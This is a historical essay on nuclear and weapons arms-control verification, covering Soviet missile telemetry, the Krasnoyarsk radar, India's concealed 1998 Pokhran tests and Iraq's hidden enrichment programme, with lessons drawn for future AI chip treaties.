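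The argument sharpened in the 1980s over a missile NATO called the SS-25. Moscow described it as a modernised version of the older SS-13, but Washington said it was a second new type, which SALT II did not allow. They disagreed partly about throw-weight, and encrypted telemetry made the dispute harder to settle. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so its ambiguous rule on encryption was only a political commitment.

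The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, was much stricter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists four ways to hide flight-test data: encrypting it, jamming the listener, broadcasting in a narrow beam, or recording it in a capsule that falls to the ground. START banned all four, along with anything else that denied full access, though it allowed encryption or capsules 11 times a year. Neither side had to prove any longer that a particular encrypted channel mattered. Both sides also had to hand over data from their tests. A government could still falsify this data, but the other side could compare it with the signals its own stations had picked up.

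### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that American analysts concluded work had been going on for several years, which would put its start at around 1980, and that planning went back at least five years before that. Newspapers put the radar's height at between 10 and 30 storeys.

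The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country can help direct a nationwide missile defence as well as warn of an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* placed the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk almost 3,000 miles (about 4,800 kilometres) from the country's north-eastern border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain.

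Nobody appears to have camouflaged the site, and Sozinov's problem with roads would have been much greater for a building that size. The most likely reason the Americans took years to notice it is that they did not expect an early-warning radar in the middle of Siberia. Once they had the photographs, they did not need to know what the builders intended, because the treaty restricted where such a radar could be and which way it could face, and the photographs showed both.

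Getting Moscow to agree to dismantle the radar took longer than finding it. In an August 1988 statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1988), the United States said it had been demanding this for more than five years and warned that there could be no START treaty while the radar stood. Construction stopped that October. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised President Bush in a letter to take the station down unconditionally. The following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in a speech that it was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Evidence of dismantling appeared only in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

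More than six years passed between the photograph and the admission. The physical evidence had been strong from the beginning, but the admission came only once Gorbachev's government wanted a new treaty and was willing to disown its predecessors' decisions.

### Inspectors, declarations and open roofs

By the 1980s many of the missiles that worried both sides were mobile. Perry had warned in 1977 that the Soviets could turn an intermediate-range SS-20 into an intercontinental missile by adding a third stage, and that satellites might not be able to tell the two apart. He thought on-site inspection might have to return to the negotiations. It did in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

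Under the INF Treaty, and later under START, each government had to declare the number, types and locations of its missiles covered by the treaty and keep the list up to date. Inspectors then visited declared sites under a yearly quota. Most of their work was simple, such as counting missiles and measuring them with a tape.

Baker explains why declarations are useful even when a government lies. If the government reports only a national total, the other side must know about many of its bases to show that the total is false, but if it gives a figure for every base, a visit to one of them may be enough to reveal the lie.

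The two sides also housed teams of about 30 monitors near three missile plants or former plants. The monitors watched the perimeter and checked anything leaving through the gates that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. Other rules made the satellites more useful. Governments had to show certain missiles in the open, sometimes by rolling back the roofs of their shelters, and START required different missile types to have features that let observers tell them apart. Under these rules, the watched side had to create signatures for the other side's cameras instead of hiding them as usual.

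Inspectors could visit only the sites a government had declared, so finding secret ones still depended on satellites, intercept stations and spies. The later New START treaty dropped the permanent monitors at the plants, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

### How well verification worked

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification to draw lessons for inspecting AI chips, and found no known major failure in the strongest systems. These were the systems for verifying the INF Treaty, START and New START between Washington and Moscow, the global sensor network for detecting nuclear tests, and the stricter form of international nuclear inspection. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. In particular, inspectors who checked only declared nuclear plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

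The record is encouraging, but it can include only violations that came to light, and only a few attempts at serious cheating are known under the strong systems. One was Russia's development of a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The Americans accused Russia about five years after development began. Baker counts this as a success because the accusation apparently came two years before testing ended, and because five years after it Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number the Soviet Union had before the treaty. The treaty's inspections had already ended, so the credit belongs mainly to American intelligence.

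Baker understates the importance of Krasnoyarsk by mentioning it only indirectly, among accusations that both governments made about radars. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites alone for verification, and the Soviets worked for years on a banned radar at Krasnoyarsk before anyone noticed.

### A weapons programme under ordinary roofs

The worst failure involved biological weapons, where there was almost nothing distinctive to photograph. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and medicines and also secretly developed biological weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, counting the military's own laboratories. The convention had no inspectors and required no declarations of the kind that START later did.

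Unlike a missile silo, which has no civilian use, a fermenter can grow bacteria for either a vaccine or a weapon, and it looks the same in both cases. From above, a vaccine plant and a weapons plant are both industrial buildings with pipes and a fence. Perry noted in 1977 that the Soviet Union was full of light industrial buildings in which it could do almost anything except field tests. He gave the example of underground grain stores, which American satellites had photographed for several years but nobody interpreted correctly until an émigré explained what they were.

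In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Outside researchers could not map where the victims had been until the 1990s, when they found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

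The Americans had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, and in the 1980s they accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. They learned how large the programme was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British teams visited four of the organisation's sites in January 1991. Their hosts had prepared for the visits and maintained that the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the convention.

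## India's concealed nuclear test preparations, 1974 to 1998

Preparations for an underground nuclear test are much easier to photograph than work at a vaccine plant, because crews have to dig a shaft, lower the device into it, run cables from the device to measuring instruments and plug the hole. India carried out such tests at Pokhran, a military range in the Thar Desert, in May 1974 and May 1998, and the United States missed the preparations both times. In 1974 hardly anyone was looking for them. By 1998 Indian engineers had a fair idea of what American analysts looked for, partly because an American ambassador had shown the Indian government a satellite photograph.

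### The surprise of 1974

US intelligence failed to detect India's preparations for its nuclear test of 18 May 1974. The State Department's intelligence bureau had warned of this risk in January 1972, after several secret reports that India was about to test. Its analysts wrote that an Indian effort to hide the preparations, for example by using an abandoned mine, "may well succeed" because Washington was giving the subject only modest priority. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified papers, includes the warning and the agencies' own post-mortem on the test.

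The post-mortem found "no sense of urgency" in the agencies, whose reporting on the subject had dwindled over the previous 20 months. An official estimate in August 1972 put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", but the post-mortem judged that the evidence in the estimate supported odds of 60–40 in favour. In 1973 John Pinajian, an American atomic energy official in Bombay, noticed that the Indians were keeping him away from important people and laboratories, and suspected that they had decided to test, but nobody followed this up. Analysts also specifically requested satellite photography but did not ask the national photo-interpretation centre to examine it.

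The 1974 case is therefore little evidence of how well India could hide a test site. Indira Gandhi's government had kept the decision to test within a small circle, but its crews at Pokhran did not have to fool anyone studying images of the site.

### The photograph of December 1995

In 1995 the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, let his scientists prepare a second test. American satellites detected the work, and Burr (2013) published some of the e-mails in which officials at the US arms control agency discussed the images. They worried most about the cables, which would carry measurements from a device in its shaft. One set of images showed a thick cable, and a later set showed two thinner cables joined together. By 15 December the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle. One official found the evidence "clear as mud". Images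 of another drill site showed trucks, people and what looked like a satellite television van.

On 10 December the State Department ordered a formal protest. Within days Frank Wisner, the American ambassador, met Rao's principal secretary, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. According to Clark's *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (2021), Wisner showed the photograph after the Indians asked why Washington expected a test, and the imagery showed the movement of vehicles and test equipment. On 15 December the New York Times reported the preparations. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India's foreign minister denied any plan to test. In January a State Department analyst correctly predicted that Rao would let the scientists prepare a test but not carry it out.

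The scientists came close to testing again in May 1996, when Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, became prime minister for less than two weeks. He authorised a test, then withdrew the order because he might not survive a confidence vote. Fair's *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) reports that American intelligence noticed more activity at Pokhran that spring but missed the most important part, the placement of at least one nuclear device in a shaft. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998), reconnaissance photographs revealed test preparations again in October 1996, and crews had cleared the site by mid-December. A year later the scientists reportedly had devices ready again, but Prime Minister I. K. Gujral opposed testing.

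### What the engineers did differently in 1998

The BJP returned to power in March 1998 with a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Vajpayee took office as prime minister on 19 March, told the scientists the next day to get ready, and gave the go-ahead for the tests around 9 April. The scientists needed 30 days to prepare them.

According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Shakti* (2001), a detailed online chronology, the army engineers at Pokhran had learned a lot since 1995 about avoiding detection by satellites. Each measure that it and Clark describe corresponds to something an American analyst might have used as an indicator.

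| What the Indians did | What it took away from the watcher |
|---|---|
| Worked mostly at night | Digging and traffic in daylight photographs |
| Returned heavy equipment to the same parking places by dawn | Changes of position from one picture to the next |
| Hung camouflage netting over the shafts | The sight of work at the shaft mouths |
| Covered cables with sand and replanted native vegetation | The cables themselves and the fresh trenches |
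| Shaped sand piles like wind-blown dunes | Recognisable heaps of spoil and filling |
| Used code words on the range's communications | Intercepted talk about shafts and devices |
| Dressed scientists in army fatigues and sent them in small groups under false names | A gathering of civilian specialists |
| Told very few people | Informants and leaks |
| Reassured American officials | A reason to look harder |

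The cables are the clearest link with 1995, when American officials spent days puzzling over them. The parking trick was meant to exploit the way analysts compare each picture with earlier ones, since a bulldozer that is always in the same place appears not to have moved. The netting was riskier. The Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that if the netting covered one of the shafts India had dug in the early 1980s, an analyst might have wondered why anyone was suddenly hiding a hole that had been open for almost two decades.

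One shaft was code-named "White House" or "Whisky" and another "Taj Mahal". Scientists said they were leaving for a conference or seminar, travelled somewhere else first, and then secretly went to Pokhran. The schedule also had to account for the wedding on 27 April of the daughter of Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, because people would have asked why he was missing the wedding preparations. India's president, who knew nothing of the plan, was due to be abroad from 26 April to 10 May, and a test in his absence would have been awkward, so the organisers chose 11 May.

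Indian leaders began reassuring American officials after the decision to test had been made. On 14 April Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, visited New Delhi with a delegation. Vajpayee told him not to worry and said that the government would first carry out a strategic review, which American observers expected to take years. Karl Inderfurth, an assistant secretary of state who was on the trip, testified in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Crisis in South Asia* (1998) that Indian leaders had promised to "do nothing to surprise us". According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, even the defence minister did not know about the tests, so some of the Indians who gave such assurances may have believed them.

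Most of these details come from accounts that appeared after the tests had succeeded, when Indians had good reason to enjoy telling the story. Clark took much of his list from a New York Times article and an Indian website. But the American inquiry into the intelligence failure confirmed the general account. Its head, retired admiral David Jeremiah, said the Indians had avoided "any characteristics that they may have learned were of value to us".

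India fired three devices on 11 May and two smaller ones on 13 May. Foreign seismometers recorded the first group but not the second, which the outside world knew about only because India announced it. Gertz (1998), in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, reported that the failure had increased American officials' doubts about monitoring the proposed global ban on nuclear tests.

### Could the crews avoid the satellites?

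Indian experts made the concealment sound easy. U. R. Rao, a member of India's Space Commission, told The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998) that it mainly required tight secrecy and little activity at the site. Diamond's Associated Press report *India able to evade satellites* (1998) quotes a physicist in New Delhi as saying that the crews only had to move people and materials while the satellites were elsewhere.

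Allen Thomson tested this a week after the first explosions. In an internet post, *India evaded sypsats?* (1998), he used orbits from public websites to calculate when five American satellites had been above Pokhran from 6 to 11 May. Three of them took optical and infrared pictures, and two carried radar. The orbits could be worked out without espionage, because amateurs had been tracking such satellites for decades with little more than binoculars and stopwatches. Thomson assumed that the crews would want at least three hours without a satellite overhead to do anything substantial.

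He found gaps of that length about twice a day, most lasting between four and seven hours. In Indian time, one usually ran from early afternoon into the evening, and the other began between two and five in the morning and lasted until nine or ten. The long gaps in his table cover about half of the period, so the crews had plenty of time to work unobserved.

The Indian crews may not have kept to the gaps between satellite passes. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's timetable, the engineers sealed the first device in its shaft at 8:30 p.m. on 10 May, and the second and third at 4 a.m. and 7:30 a.m. the next day. Thomson's table lists six satellite passes between the first sealing and the last. The crews worked through that night, the most revealing of the whole operation, and must have been relying on darkness and covers, or on luck. The Americans may not have taken pictures on all six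 passes. Thomson also wondered whether other, secret satellites were filling the gaps, in which case the Indians could not have calculated every pass.

The tests of 11 May fell in a gap between satellite passes, nearly two hours after one and two and a half hours before the next. This timing seems to have been unplanned. The scientists had meant to fire at nine that morning, but waited until 3:43 in the afternoon because the wind was blowing towards inhabited areas and they could not be sure that the shafts would contain all the radioactive material. Krishnan and Jose (1998), in *Feint and jab*, claim that India chose a Monday afternoon because American analysts would not be at work, but the original plan to fire in the morning weakens that explanation.

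George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told members of Congress that India had chosen the sandstorm season to blind the satellites. Blowing sand would have helped cover tyre tracks, but dust does little to stop radar, and Thomson noted that the claim would need checking against local weather reports. The 30 days of preparation and the president's travels also offer a simpler explanation for the date.

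### The diversion at Chandipur

The most popular part of the story concerns a missile range at Chandipur on India's east coast, more than 1,600 kilometres from Pokhran. The Indians supposedly prepared to test a small anti-aircraft missile there, the Trishul, and brought in extra equipment to make this look like a test of the Agni, a ballistic missile that interested the Americans much more. Satellite coverage then supposedly shifted from Pokhran to Chandipur. An Indian newspaper published this account four days after the first tests, and Krishnan and Jose repeated it within the week. Clark presents it in 2021 as the final step of the deception plan, but qualifies the key point with "reportedly".

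When a reporter asked Jeremiah about it, he said, "I wouldn't give too much credence to that report." He had seen the classified evidence, so there is good reason to prefer his answer. The CIA's director had commissioned his inquiry, so he might have wanted to play down an embarrassing trick, but he admitted to several other embarrassing things in the same half hour or so.

The story also fits badly with what is known about the photographs. Burr writes that satellite imagery could have given early warning but nobody analysed it in time, and Jeremiah's team found things in the images that might have raised the alarm when it reviewed them. If the satellites had been pointed mostly elsewhere, there would have been few pictures of Pokhran to miss. The story may still have some basis. American officials told Fair that they had considered India's missile programme a more pressing problem than a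 nuclear test, so their attention was on missiles, whether or not anyone in India had arranged it.

### The Jeremiah inquiry

The US government learned of the tests from television. In *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings, 2004), Strobe Talbott, who was deputy secretary of state at the time, recalls hearing the news from the State Department's intelligence chief, whose deputy had got it from CNN. When Talbott called the deputy director of the CIA for details, he found that the deputy director had not yet heard. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, later said of the agencies' performance, "We did not get it right. Period" (*Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 1998).

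Tenet gave Jeremiah, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ten days to find out why the tests had surprised the United States. The report is still classified, but Jeremiah took questions on 2 June and the CIA (1998) published the transcript. When asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he said "About equal." When asked whether India had practised deception, he would say only that it had "an effective denial activity". That description is too narrow. The nets and buried cables were denial, but the fatigues, the parked bulldozers and the promises to Richardson were deception, meant to make Americans believe something untrue.

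The United States regularly assigned one analyst to the task. Jeremiah put ten analysts and three support staff on the same material for about five days, and they could "begin to piece together things" that might have pointed to a test. They already knew that India had tested, but the comparison still suggests that the concealment was good enough to get past one busy analyst but perhaps not a team.

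The agencies were collecting far more images than they could analyze. Jeremiah said there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor" at the end of each day. The same thing had happened in 1974, and *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) finds the two post-mortems strikingly similar. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, offers the explanation that money for an expensive collection system is easier to justify than money for people to analyze what it collects. Satellites monitored Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and states that Washington considered rogues had priority.

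The Americans may have had one last chance to detect the test before it happened. According to Diamond, the first clear signs emerged late on Sunday night, American time, when none of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert. In the Nuclear Weapon Archive's version, one analyst spotted suspicious activity about six hours before the explosions and was waiting for someone to review it when India announced the tests. Jeremiah did not know who had been on duty. If either version is right, the wind delay at Pokhran gave the Americans several extra hours that they did not use.

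Jeremiah put most emphasis on what analysts and policymakers believed. They assumed that the BJP would drop the awkward parts of its manifesto once in office, as Western politicians often do, and could not see why India would give up trade and aid for a test. On 13 April, a few days after Vajpayee had approved the test, the CIA issued a paper on the new government's prospects that hardly mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that policy would not change soon. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had encouraged this complacency by rating India's technical ability low. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that analysts should have expected both a test and an attempt to hide it, regardless of what the satellites detected.

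The analysts' failure to notice the preparations is easier to excuse because India had kept the Pokhran site close to readiness since 1995. Trucks and crews had come and gone for years without a test, so a little more traffic in the spring of 1998 did not stand out. The Israelis had the same difficulty with Egyptian manoeuvres before October 1973. Egypt seems to have created its false alarms partly on purpose, while India's came mostly from prime ministers changing their minds about testing.

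### What it cost to show the photograph

Wisner's protest made an indicator at least partly useless for detecting later test preparations. Best and Clark both connect the protest with the better concealment of 1998, and Jeremiah agreed that "we probably did suffer a little bit" from disclosures by the ambassador and the press, but he defended the decision. Intelligence is worth having only if a government uses it, and Jeremiah believed that using it had "probably averted a test" in 1995 and 1996.

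It is hard to establish whether American pressure kept Rao from testing. Burr thinks Rao was never going to take the last step, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. If so, Washington gave away useful intelligence to stop a test that would not have happened. Richelson attributes Rao's retreat to American pressure. In December 1995, American officials doubted that Rao had made up his mind, but they knew he was under heavy pressure to test. They decided that using a photograph that might dissuade him was worth more than keeping it secret.

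The loss in 1998 was also smaller than it looks. Jeremiah did not think a warning would have stopped Vajpayee, and many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed. Washington would mainly have gained a few weeks to try to dissuade Pakistan, which tested its own weapons on 28 May. Fair found that the US government had no plan for dealing with an Indian test, so it is not clear that it would have used those weeks well. The disclosure seems to have been a reasonable trade-off, provided American pressure did have some influence on Rao.

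Wisner could perhaps have revealed less by protesting without showing the Indians the satellite photograph. American negotiators had shown similar caution in the dispute over encrypted missile telemetry, when they refused to tell the Soviets which signals they needed. But without the photograph, the Indians could have dismissed the complaint. They would also have learned a few days later from the New York Times that satellites had detected the preparations, though a newspaper story gives an engineer less to work with than a photograph.

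The more avoidable mistake was relying so heavily on imagery after the protest. Jeremiah said that once a government has given away some indicators, it has to get better at finding others, and that it need not reveal everything it has. Clark similarly argues that analysts should have known by then that this reliance was risky. They had few other sources, however. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee complained of a shortage of human informants in India, and the code words were meant to thwart eavesdroppers.

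If the Indians learned from the photograph which signs to hide, the adaptation lag was at most about 29 months, from mid-December 1995 to 11 May 1998. It was probably much shorter, because the engineers spent most of that time waiting for a prime minister who would authorise a test. Nets, sand and a parking rule take days or weeks to organise, and the entire final operation took 52 days from Vajpayee's first instruction to the explosion.

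The near-tests in between narrow the range a little. By May 1996, five months after the protest, the team could put a device in a shaft without the Americans noticing, although they saw that something was going on. Photographs from that October suggest that the concealment was still incomplete after ten months, unless the crews were making little effort because they had no permission to test. Nobody has published when the engineers adopted each measure. It is also unclear how well the 1998 methods would have worked under closer scrutiny, since they succeeded when there was only one regular analyst and a backlog of unexamined photographs.

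## Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the false alarm of 2003

Iraq hid an entire nuclear industry through the 1980s, whereas India's engineers had to hide only a few weeks of work at a test range that American analysts already knew about. American agencies learned how large Iraq's programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. They then made the opposite mistake, and by 2002 they were so sure that Iraq was hiding weapons that finding none no longer made them doubt it.

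### A new route to the bomb

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad that could have made plutonium for weapons. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who seems to have run Iraq's nuclear programme, told UN inspectors ten years later that the government had responded by switching to uranium enrichment. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two of those inspectors, reports his explanation that enrichment would also give the country useful factories and trained staff. *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), part of the US Air Force's official Gulf War Air Power Survey, concludes that Iraq wanted a programme that was harder to bomb. Iraq pursued several enrichment methods at once and spread the work over many sites, which fits the Air Force's explanation better.

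A uranium bomb needs metal that is about 90 percent uranium-235, but natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. In electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a machine fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so separate pockets can collect the two isotopes. The radius of each path grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6 percent. That was some six millimetres in the larger Iraqi machines, where the beam curved with a radius of about a metre. Each machine collects very little at a time, so a bomb programme needs dozens of them, with huge magnets and a lot of electricity.

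The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, in the Second World War and then abandoned them. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, neither Washington nor Moscow believed that anyone would go back to such an outdated method, although the details had been public for decades. Intelligence agencies also assumed they would spot an EMIS programme early because of its size and electricity use.

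The plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, showed few outward signs of its purpose. Power reached the site through an underground line from a substation several kilometres away, and more buried cables carried it to the main building. Two plain buildings beside it held about 130 one-megawatt transformers. The site had no visible air defences and no rings of fences, because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi workshops finished them.

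Iraq may have chosen EMIS for practical reasons rather than because Western analysts had stopped thinking about it. The country had cheap hydroelectric power to spare, and no export controls covered the components. But secrecy did affect some choices. The Iraqis told inspectors that they had dropped another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the equipment would have attracted attention.

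This work took far longer than covering a shaft with nets. Scientists began exploring EMIS in 1982, but engineers did not start installing production machines at Tarmiya until January 1990, more than eight years after the raid.

### Two targets on the list

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Tuwaitha twice a year throughout this period. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, explains that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and did not search the other buildings, where Iraq was building its first EMIS machines.

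In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated programme, according to the *Case Study* on Iraq in the 2005 report of the Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. The air planners' target list of 16 January 1991, the day before the bombing began, contained only two nuclear sites, Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim.

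The Americans singled out Tarmiya largely by luck. A plane diverted from another mission hit its biggest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans concluded that the building was important, but still thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Heavy raids destroyed it, along with an identical complex at Ash Sharqat in the north, which planners had classified as a missile site. The Americans did not bomb Al Furat, where Iraq was preparing to make centrifuges. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that it had looked like a general industrial facility.

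By the end of the war the list of nuclear targets had grown to eight, and the Defense Intelligence Agency considered five of them destroyed and two damaged. This assessment covered only the sites the agency knew about. By the end of October 1991 UN inspection teams had uncovered 21 nuclear facilities, 16 of which they classed as main ones, according to the Air Power Survey, which cites the IAEA's *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq* (1991). Thorne's lists, arranged by function, name 19 places, 11 of them connected with enrichment. The Air Power Survey concludes that the bombing had merely "inconvenienced" the programme.

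### The convoy at Fallujah

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and let inspectors see them. In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. The first IAEA team arrived in May and found that the Iraqis had stripped the wrecked buildings at Tuwaitha, demolished some of them further and spread rubble from elsewhere over the traces. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said had made transformers, the inspectors noticed an electrical supply far too large for that.

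Three kinds of evidence then emerged. An Iraqi who said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge EMIS project fled the country during the first team's visit. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Satellite images showed the Iraqis digging up large discs, which were parts of the EMIS magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had gone.

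On 23 June the second team tried to enter a military camp at Abu Ghraib where the discs had gone. Guards kept out the inspectors, who could hear heavy machinery starting up inside. When the Iraqis let them in three days later, the camp was empty. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), analysts in Washington followed the equipment on satellite images to a compound near Fallujah and sent Kay a coded message through Bahrain.

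The team arrived at Fallujah on 28 June without warning. The guards again refused to let it in, but allowed some members to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove some 30 kilometres around the camp to catch the convoy. Many loads were only partly covered because the drivers had left in a hurry. Iraqi security men fired at the photographers and searched them, but failed to find the film. The Iraqis later assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors examine it for two days. The inspectors found nothing suspicious in it.

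Finding and identifying the discs took both satellites and inspectors. A satellite could follow a disc to a camp but could not establish what it was for, and without a tip the inspectors would have had hundreds of camps to choose from. The Iraqis also exposed the equipment by moving it. The discs had stayed out of sight while buried, but the move involved cranes and a hundred trucks, which were easy to spot.

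On 7 July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Iraq had designed the main hall at Tarmiya for 70 separators. Eight were running when the bombing began, and workers were assembling another 17. At full capacity, the plant could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year, but it had produced only about 600 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent.

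The Iraqis still denied that they had meant to build a weapon. Acting on intelligence, the sixth team searched two buildings in central Baghdad on 23 and 24 September and found designs for a bomb, along with staff and purchasing records. One of the buildings was across the street from hotels the inspectors had been using for months. Guards held the team in a car park for four days, during which its members read documents to headquarters over the telephone. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna. In October Iraq acknowledged the weapons research.

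### How analysts came to expect concealment

The discovery embarrassed the agencies and changed how they judged Iraq, which had hidden a programme that, by one estimate, employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. For years, inspectors kept finding signs of further concealment. The IAEA's *Photo Gallery 2, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* shows one example, equipment that the Iraqis had melted into steel ingots.

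The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq did so after a particularly intrusive inspection in late June, probably the one at Fallujah. The Survey Group also concluded that work on enriching uranium had essentially ended that year. According to a 2006 CIA review quoted by Time, the Iraqi leadership "appears to have panicked" and eliminated the evidence along with the weapons. When Iraq later said the weapons were gone, it had no good way to prove it.

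In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government feared what he would reveal, so it released a great deal of information about its past work. According to the CIA review, Iraq did change its policy, but Western analysts took the new documents mainly as proof of how much it had been able to hide.

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. The following year, US intelligence agencies told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had resumed weapons work, but that "given its past behavior, this type of activity must be regarded as likely" (quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*).

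The WMD Commission found that by 2002 analysts were in effect asking for proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. After the war, the Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

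### The tanker trucks

The official American estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it made in the previous year. Until then, American intelligence agencies had estimated a stockpile of 10 to 100 tonnes and had found no evidence of large-scale production.

The change was based mostly on satellite photographs of trucks. At about 11 sites, analysts saw what they called Samarra-type tankers, a distinctive model that had regularly accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and in 1991. They took the tankers as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. Because they saw so many, they inferred that Iraq had already issued the weapons to its army, and that its factories must therefore have been producing them again within the past year.

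Each inference depended on the one before. If an analyst gave each of the three, say, a 70 percent chance of being right, assuming the previous ones were, the chance that all three were right would be only 34 percent (0.7³). The commission criticised the agencies for failing to carry the uncertainty forward in this way. It also noted that a tanker could be carrying water or standing by in case of fire.

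An even simpler possible explanation for the apparent increase in traffic is that analysts had more pictures. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, with a large expansion in March 2002, the month in which analysts began to see more trucks. It had not regularly photographed one of the most important sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, before then. Many analysts did not know that coverage had expanded, so they were unaware of this possibility.

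After the invasion, the Survey Group investigated the 11 sites, two of them in depth, and found no chemical weapons. American imagery analysts looked at Al Musayyib again, this time with interviews of its former commanders, and concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

### When seeing nothing is evidence

Some invented numbers show what was wrong with the reasoning. Suppose analysts put the chance of a secret Iraqi programme at 70 percent. They think Iraq hides things so well that satellites would see nothing suspicious 90 percent of the time if the programme existed. If it did not exist, the satellites would also see nothing suspicious 90 percent of the time, with false alarms making up the rest. The satellites see nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a programme is now

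0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.70,

exactly what it was before. More empty photographs of the same kind would not change it either.

Now suppose that inspectors on the ground would miss a real programme only half the time. If they find nothing, the estimated probability of a programme falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.27), or about 56 percent. A second, independent search that finds nothing lowers it to about 42 percent. Finding nothing becomes informative once the search has a fair chance of detecting a real programme.

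If satellites would see nothing 90 percent of the time whether or not Iraq had a programme, they would also see something suspicious 10 percent of the time in both cases, so a suspicious sighting of no particular kind is not evidence of a programme. Analysts who disregarded empty pictures because Iraq was good at hiding therefore needed a specific reason to think that tankers were more common around chemical weapons than around ordinary ammunition. They had such a reason from the 1980s, but they do not seem to have checked how often Iraq used the same tankers for other jobs.

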